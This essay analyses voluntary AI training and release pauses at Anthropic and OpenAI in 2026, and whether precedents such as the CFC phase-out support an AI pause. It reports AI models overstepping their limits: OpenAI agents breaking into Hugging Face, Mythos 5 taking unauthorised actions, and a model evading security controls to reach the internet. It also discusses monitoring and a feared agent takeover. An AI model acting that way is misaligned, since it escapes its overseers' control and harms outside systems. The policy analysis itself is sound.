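In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger and larger versions over the next nine months. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical history on a personal blog, attributes the decision to withhold the full version to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark. Dario Amodei led the team that built the model, and he and Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

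OpenAI lost no sales by delaying the release of the full-sized GPT-2 in 2019, because it had no commercial products. The delay also did not keep the technology scarce for long. In August, two graduate students released a replica they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions.

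Anthropic probably lost more by delaying its first Claude model. The model was ready in the summer of 2022, but Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held it back for roughly six months because the technology was so new that nobody was sure how safe it was. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Nobody knows how an earlier Claude would have sold, but Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous. Anthropic also made the decision privately, so the delay could not have encouraged anyone else to wait.

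### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a conditional commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic said this implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. As with DuPont's 1975 promise on chlorofluorocarbons, the company that made the commitment decided whether the condition was met. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy, so the company could openly cancel the promise whenever it was willing to accept the criticism.

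It did so in February 2026. The promise had been in place for about 29 months and is not known to have stopped a training run in that time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) calls the change a rollback of the earlier commitment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued similarly in the new policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision, had never thought the value of such policies depended on ironclad promises. He had hoped that voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do.

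Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. By the time the company withdrew its promise, Congress had still not passed the binding rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. Anthropic's models were also much closer to the capabilities that might require a pause, so keeping the promise was becoming harder.

Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. If it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or the lead is gone. Requiring a lead makes some sense, since a pause by the leading company can delay the frontier only for as long as its lead lasts. But Anthropic itself judges the size of its lead and the seriousness of the risk, and a company that wanted to keep going could honestly be unsure of either.

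Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no point at which anyone had to act. Other critics asked what Anthropic was doing to bring about outside rules, if safety could not be left to companies. A defender of the new policy replied that it did this by publishing the risks of Anthropic's models, setting out what the whole industry would need to do, and inviting independent evaluators. Those steps may well help to get a law passed, but they do not stop a training run in the meantime.

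### The halts of 2026

The table covers the five best-documented voluntary halts of 2026.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations | The model's ability to find security flaws | No end date | Anyone could see it was not on general sale |
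| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | A security incident and a possible "Critical" rating | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run | None known |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Other training | Two security incidents | Several weeks | None known |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A model gained unauthorised internet access | 11 days | None known |
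| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Research and sales of current models | None, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, in principle |

Claude Mythos Preview, like GPT-2, was a delayed release. In April Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not stop building stronger models, and Mythos 5 was in use by the summer.

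The table leaves out two interruptions that the US government imposed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's suspension lasted 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). During that time, customers lost access to models they were already using, which did not happen in any of the voluntary halts.

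These orders also affect how much credit the later halts deserve. No order in force required OpenAI to slow down in August, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI informed the administration of its plans in advance, and a White House official told Axios that it had done so voluntarily.

### OpenAI applies its own rule

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also promised in its Preparedness Framework to pause development of a model that reached the policy's "Critical" level of danger, so that the company could work out further safeguards.

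On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, wherever security did not yet meet a stricter standard. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

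OpenAI gave more details on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to gather evidence that the models would behave as intended. Many other tasks involving Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure computers, with safety research to be moved first.

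The condition in OpenAI's promise was much more specific than DuPont's "reputable evidence". The promise worked fairly well in that OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, whereas DuPont had waited for measured damage.

It is less clear that the promise caused the pause. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. In its August statement, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Critical finding as reasons for slowing down. Fortune reported that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Still, OpenAI would probably have had to stop some work after the break-in,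 regardless of what the framework required.

OpenAI also decided alone when its security was good enough to resume, and it announced that it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A broader framework could be stricter, since the old one paid less attention to dangers during training. But OpenAI is not ideally placed to write it, having just found out how burdensome its earlier promise was to keep.

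The halt was brief, and Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI also has a much narrower pause rule for its daily work. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike the promise about whole models, this rule has a measurable time limit, but only people inside OpenAI can see whether staff follow it.

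### Pauses after security incidents

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training. According to Nolan, it had stopped work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Five months before those incidents, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. A written promise was evidently not necessary for a halt of a few weeks with an obvious security problem to fix, though it would have mattered more if the problem had taken a year to fix.

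OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet. The pause covered all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with software tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October.

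The September halt was short but covered more stages of work than the August one. OpenAI had spent August strengthening its isolated test environments, but a model still got out of one a month later, which raises doubt about how much the August halt achieved. The August work may have helped OpenAI notice the problem or prevented something worse, but a pause only gives engineers time to make repairs that can still fail.

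### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

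By "pacing" he meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders would confirm they had. He did not mean halting training. He thought the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, and he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

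This argument has some merit, since safety researchers need something to study. But it implies that the right time to pause comes only when models are already dangerous enough to be worth studying, which is also when stopping costs a company most.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic itself had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress.

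Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its current models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period as well. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

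### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". StanislavKrym quotes him as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The figure comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In the model, better AI does more of the research, so the next improvement comes sooner. Forecasters can change one input, such as the date of a pretraining run, and see how much the arrival of dangerous AI shifts. Because they are very uncertain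 about the inputs, they look at many possible futures and report the middle result.

The estimate is small mainly because the forecasters assume that Anthropic's research continues. While pretraining is paused, staff can keep testing new methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they discover. Anthropic loses only the extra help its researchers would have had from getting the new model six weeks earlier.

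Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 per cent faster. Getting it 42 days later would set the company back about two and a half days (6 per cent of 42). If the model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set the company back 42 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much better the next model is at research than the current one. Lifland thinks his group's figure is slightly too low.

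Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, while the AI Futures Project estimates when dangerous AI will arrive. The two questions are connected, because a six-week delay to one run uses up six weeks of a company's lead only if its other work also stops. If the AI Futures Project is right that research continues almost as usual, the delay does little for safety by slowing progress, and Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its lead. It does give up some sales, because the finished model will probably reach customers later.

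The delay could still be useful if Anthropic makes the weights hard to steal before it trains the model. The forecasters' estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, but Amodei's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Anyone judging the delay by that purpose will have to find out in January what Anthropic fixed.

### The 14-day rule

The AI Futures Project expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The second delay is longer because the company would have to wait again with each new generation of models.

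Amodei would like a law that sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's model. The 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The total delays are no longer than this because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results agree with Lifland's but do not independently confirm them, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model.

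Even the 60-day version would gain about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei wrote about in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about the 14-day rule. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. If, as he supposes for the sake of argument, superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, the waits add up to 84 days.

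Amodei calls the rule a "first small step", and it is probably best judged as a trial. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, also sees some value in practising the technique. A company that has run a 14-day wait several times will know what goes wrong, and legislators considering a 90-day wait will have an example to study.

### Who could check

A halt on a release is easy to check, because customers can see whether a product is on sale. Training is harder to check because it happens inside a company's own data centres. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September that they had paused training, the public could rely only on the companies' statements, and Anthropic announced its pause after it had taken place.

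The November delay is harder still to verify, because Anthropic put off something that had not begun. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training, which would make the "delay" an ordinary gap between runs. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that an employee would expose a fraud. An employee seems likely to expose an outright invention, but less likely to speak up if managers had discussed a November start and never fixed a date.

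Amodei's proposed solution is embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation such as METR who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In September Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and by the end of November it had begun working with some. A White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

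Evaluators with this access could settle the question about November by examining the training schedule, chip reservations, and the messages in which managers decided to wait. However, no evaluator is known to have publicly confirmed the delay, and a company that invites its own inspectors can usually ask them to leave. These inspectors also cannot block training or releases. The American nuclear industry's inspectors had a regulator that could act on their findings, and Amodei wants the government to have a similar power to block dangerous training and releases.

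*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a technique that makes the waiting period easier to verify. Before using a new version of a model, the company sends an auditor a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Changing the weights even slightly would change the hash, so the company cannot later swap in a different model, and the auditor never has to see the weights. The waiting period starts on the date the company files the hash, and until it ends, the company may use that version only for safety tests.

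A hash proves which model the company registered and when, but not that nobody used the model early, so the auditor would still need access to the company's records or to somebody inside the company. The proposal also has to define when a new model is different enough to start a new wait. Otherwise a company could make many small improvements and register none of them.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but it did not put a figure on either. The only number it published is for a continuing expense, monitoring its models, which takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. Over a year, this could easily exceed the cost of two pauses that together lasted 25 days.

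A company that is short of computing power might also use chips from a paused training run to serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many people were using Astra in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It is not known whether OpenAI reassigned chips in this way later that month, but the possibility means that outsiders cannot calculate the cost of a pause just by multiplying its length by the price of the chips.

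Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. Investors evidently did not think a six-week halt would do the company much harm. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. As with 3M's announcement in 2000, one day's share price is weak evidence of what the halt cost.

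The transfer of staff may be a larger sacrifice than delaying a training run. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A training run can start the day after a delay ends, but bringing back a hundred specialists who have begun new projects takes longer. The transfer is therefore a better sign that Anthropic means to change its pace.

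Anthropic also had something to gain. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

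### Whether rivals slowed down

In a report of 4 June called *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic asked other companies to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before. The timing invites suspicion, since the appeal made Anthropic's technology sound powerful and required nothing of Anthropic unless others agreed. No other company publicly agreed at the time.

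The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The letter asked for preparations and did not yet ask any company to slow down, as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Mowshowitz, points out. This made it easy for employees to sign and for employers to tolerate. It may still have influenced how companies described their halts. OpenAI presented its two-week pause in August as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and Fortune noted that the wording resembled the letter's.

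OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses came close together, but there is no good evidence that one caused the other. Both companies had security incidents in July, and each had its own reasons to pause. Anthropic disclosed its pause two weeks after OpenAI gave details of its own, so OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to pausing.

The companies came closest to a public agreement in September. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. By that night, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, had spoken against slowing down on 10 September.

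Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have paused any training afterwards. They may have delayed work without announcing it, as Anthropic did in the summer. Meta had also reported security problems like OpenAI's, so it had a similar reason to stop. Publicly agreeing that everyone should slow down does not commit a company to anything. Apart from their statements, there is little public evidence that these companies changed their behaviour in 2026. No Chinese company has announced a pause for safety either.

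OpenAI replied to Anthropic's November delay with a proposal. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

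OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Lower scores tend to go with greater ability. OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

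OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. It had less reason to, because it had already lost 11 days in the autumn. It argued that shared rules were needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) compares the two essays, which agree on much. But Anthropic set a date for its next training run, while OpenAI described a rule that would bind OpenAI only after others had accepted it.

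Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread without an agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could plausibly work for embedded evaluators, a practice that a competitor can copy without falling behind. It is less promising for pauses, because if a researcher chose Anthropic for delaying a model, a competitor would have to delay its own model to win that person back.

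Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up everyone else. Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to be more careful but also pushes them to move faster. Both effects were visible in 2026, when Anthropic delayed one pretraining run by six weeks and AI, by Amodei's account, had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

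## Whether the precedents support an AI pause

The training pauses of 2026 mostly lasted weeks, but many people who worry about AI want a pause of months or years. Some cite older halts as evidence that this is possible. In a 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, David Manheim pointed to the successful bans on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and human cloning. According to Quartz, Jack Clark of Anthropic prefers the example of nuclear diplomacy, in which fierce rivals still limited their weapons.

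A complete argument from the corporate and scientific cases needs four premises:

1. Companies and researchers have halted valuable technologies.
2. They gave up something of real worth.
3. Their halts did some good before rivals undid them.
4. AI resembles those cases in the respects that mattered.

If all four are true, an AI pause is feasible and would probably be useful.

### Companies and researchers have stopped before

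Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog lists many technologies that somebody could have pursued but did not. Governments began or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

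Maas thinks his list of cases of restraint is probably too short. Some decisions to stop left no public record, and people remember weapons that were built and treaties that failed more readily than weapons that nobody built. Anyone who judges from memory will therefore underestimate how often restraint happens.

Maas's list is less helpful for predicting what companies will do, because most of its entries are government programmes, and governments don't lose customers when they give up a weapon. Several entries also have little to do with restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody saw the opportunity, and French hovertrains failed because of officials' conflicts of interest. Maas himself sorts the cases by cause and finds that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion explains a few of them.

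People also forget moratoria that failed. Some companies abandon a moratorium without announcing it, so a list compiled from announcements will include some that did not last.

Still, competitors do sometimes stop, and a few good examples are enough to show this. DuPont stopped making CFCs, 3M stopped making PFOS, and molecular biologists put off experiments that they knew how to do.

### The largest sacrifices were not voluntary

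The best evidence that people have given up something valuable comes from AI Impacts, whose researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies in detail. The estimates below are from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value passed up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners who opposed experiments |
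| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Laws, costly safety rules and local opposition |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Ethics boards |

These are enormous sums, but it is unclear who could have collected them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. If a technology would be worth $1 trillion to the world and its developer could keep 1 per cent, the developer who forgoes it resists a temptation of $10 billion. AI Impacts cannot say whether the figure for its cases is closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

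When a technology is delayed, the company selling it can lose much less than the public does. Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But Pfizer could not have charged for most of that benefit, and demand was not changing fast enough for a later start to reduce its sales much. Similarly, nuclear power would have given many people cleaner air, but power companies could not have charged them for it.

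AI Impacts replies that some of the value was easy to capture. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Governments also spend money on public health, so benefits spread across a population should motivate them even if they don't motivate a company. This reply is good for cases where a government made the decision.

Italy banned nuclear power by law, and American safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Drug companies needed approval from ethics boards before they could infect anyone. These cases show that societies can keep a valuable technology out of use, which matters for proposals to pause AI by law, but they are not evidence that a company will give up large profits voluntarily.

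The voluntary corporate cases have the opposite weakness, because it is fairly clear what the companies could have earned, and it wasn't much. CFCs and PFOS each brought in about 2 per cent of their makers' revenue, and police facial recognition brought in a far smaller share of Amazon's. AI Impacts lists CFCs only as a plausible case that it has not investigated. Most of the large sacrifices were forced on companies.

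AI companies stand to lose much more from a pause. AI Impacts expected them to capture the value of their technology more easily than the developers of nuclear power or geoengineering could. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by the time it proposed a coordinated pause in June 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes a more general objection to using precedents: there have been few technologies, if any, that could raise economic output tenfold, so there is little history of regulating them.

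An advocate can answer that a pause only delays a technology rather than abandoning it. A company that holds back a model for six weeks can still sell it afterward, provided its customers haven't left, which depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

### What a halt can achieve before rivals catch up

Cases outside the three main ones provide solid support for the claim that halts did some good. Rivals replaced only a small part of 3M's PFOS, and the Amazon soy moratorium reduced deforestation for years. DuPont's announcement probably helped persuade governments to aim for zero CFC production. Facial recognition is the obvious counterexample, because American police could buy it from other vendors throughout the halts.

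Even a halt that rivals eventually undo might give society time to learn about the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which society learns about a technology in two ways, by developing it and by waiting. Developing is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if society learns that the technology is too dangerous. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much people can learn without building anything more powerful.

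The recombinant DNA moratorium is a discouraging precedent for an AI pause, because most of the reassurance about safety came from experiments that scientists did after it ended. *Technology Speed Limits* is similarly discouraging about the six-month AI pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. It calls the proposal premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and researchers had learned a great deal from building them. This assessment dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it does not take that incident into account.

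Amodei agrees about 2023 but thinks extra time would be useful now. If he is right, an AI pause could be more productive than the biologists' pause, because researchers could keep experimenting on existing models.

A halt on use can also slow a technology's development. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by the same percentage. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts is unsure whether AI would follow this pattern. The pattern seems unlikely to apply when a company withholds a model from customers but uses it internally, because the company's researchers keep learning from the model.

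### AI compared with the three main cases

AI resembles the older cases in some ways. AI Impacts expects social norms to restrain AI companies as they have restrained drug companies, which could lose their standing in medicine if they infected volunteers without approval. Its cases also suggest that accidents shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of AI may still cite the Hugging Face incident in the 2040s.

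Maas himself names three features that seem to have helped people give up technologies on their own in the past, and which he found absent or weaker in AI:

- a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way;
- a single institution with strong control of the technology;
- public aversion.

AI companies sell every improvement as they make it, and several can build frontier models. Public aversion to AI is a more promising basis for a pause. In 2023, a year after Maas wrote, the campaigner Holly Elmore argued that the public in most Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it.

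The table compares AI with the three main cases on seven features.

| | Police facial recognition | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Other cloud services | New chemicals at higher prices | Other experiments | Existing models |
| Revenue at stake | Very little | About 2 per cent at DuPont | None | Most of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, if the pause is long |
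| Capable rivals | Many specialist vendors | A limited number of chemical companies | A small field of laboratories | A few leading companies |
| Foreign or hidden rivals | Foreign vendors selling openly | Foreign producers under the same treaty | A secret Soviet programme | Chinese companies, and possibly secret training |
| Visibility of a breach | Low | Fairly high | High if scientists published | High for releases, low for training |
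| Speed of progress | Moderate | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Test for ending the halt | A future law, at Microsoft | None needed for a permanent exit | Containment rules | None agreed |

AI companies can more easily afford a short pause because they have existing models to sell. That doesn't help in a long pause, because customers will leave once rivals offer something clearly better. DuPont's substitutes were different, since its customers had to buy them or find another way to do without CFCs. The share of revenue at stake makes an AI pause of any length harder to sustain, and increasingly so as the pause goes on. Google and Meta could bear the loss more easily than Anthropic because they have large advertising businesses.

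A joint pause is easier to arrange because only a few companies lead AI development. Five chief executives can negotiate directly, and each can monitor the other four. But if one company refuses to pause, it can keep advancing the frontier on its own.

Competition from Chinese companies is a weaker objection to a short pause than to a long one. If they are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, they could overtake an American company that stops for two years, but not one that stops for six weeks. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, complains that Anthropic's June report never mentions China, although a global pause would be impossible without China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that mutual restraint can benefit both countries, but only while each would still have time to respond if it caught the other secretly advancing.

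Unlike the biologists, AI companies don't need to publish their work, so outsiders would find it harder to see whether they were keeping to a pause. This counts against any AI pause that depends on trust. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear power plant is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

Governments could make breaches more visible. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and to track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this capacity an "off switch" and want governments to build it before they agree on when to use it. None of the three main precedents required so much preparation; the biologists, for example, only published a letter.

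When AI progress is fast, a company that pauses falls further behind rivals that don't. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If a company stopped for seven months, as the biologists did, and its rivals kept up that pace, the tasks their models could complete would more than triple in length. But fast progress also makes each month of delay more useful, because without the delay, safety researchers would have a much more capable system to deal with by the end of the month.

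Better algorithms would also weaken a long pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much after five years. A limit on computation that looked strict at the start would by then allow far more capable models, unless governments lowered it or restricted research on algorithms.

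Open-ended AI pauses have no agreed test for when they should end, which counts against them. At Asilomar, scientists could match experiments to laboratories of different security levels, using methods that microbiologists already knew. AI companies have no comparable set of precautions that most experts would accept as sufficient.

The seven features leave out another difference between CFCs and AI, which is how well a partial halt works. The harm from CFCs increased with the amount companies released, so a phase-out that missed a few factories still protected most of the ozone layer. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a halt could fail completely even if 95 per cent of developers observed it.

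AI is similar enough to the precedents for them to support a pause of weeks, or perhaps a few months, by a company that is ahead. The comparison mostly fails for a pause of years, because the pause would cost much more and breaches would be harder to detect.

### Does a lone pause only change who leads?

The opposite argument is that if a careful company stops, its rivals will continue at the same speed and one of them will take the lead. The world would then reach dangerous AI just as soon, but a less careful company would be developing it.

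Anthropic's June report supports part of this argument. Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. It did not claim that the field would move just as fast as before. That stronger claim comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, which paraphrases Anthropic as saying that a lone pause would shift the frontier "rather than slowing it".

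A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with numbers. In the example, a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping permanently would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Even someone appalled by a 20 per cent risk of a bad outcome could reasonably decide to continue.

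With the same numbers, a shorter pause could make sense. Suppose the extra time would raise the company's chance of success to 90 per cent if it kept its lead. Pausing would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead was below one in three. At exactly one in three, the overall chance of success would be two thirds of 90 per cent plus one third of 60 per cent, or 80 per cent, the same as without a pause. A lone pause is therefore not always useless, because its value depends on its length and the size of the company's lead.

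Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pauses and spends its lead on safety research. If the West were two years ahead of China, he writes, the right length would be 1.9999 years. In theory, the leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement, and the frontier would not advance while it paused.

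In practice, a lab may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how far ahead it is. Alexander says that supporters of the idea therefore want to estimate both conservatively. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers a more realistic case, in which a leading company has a lead of two to nine months that it can use to make its AI trustworthy. Lifland doubts that this is long enough. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

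Alexander also describes the problem of "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, companies can suddenly train much larger models. Gradual progress lets people find faults in fairly simple systems, and a pause might replace it with one big jump. This is a serious objection to a long pause that stops training but not chip production, though it matters much less for a six-week pause.

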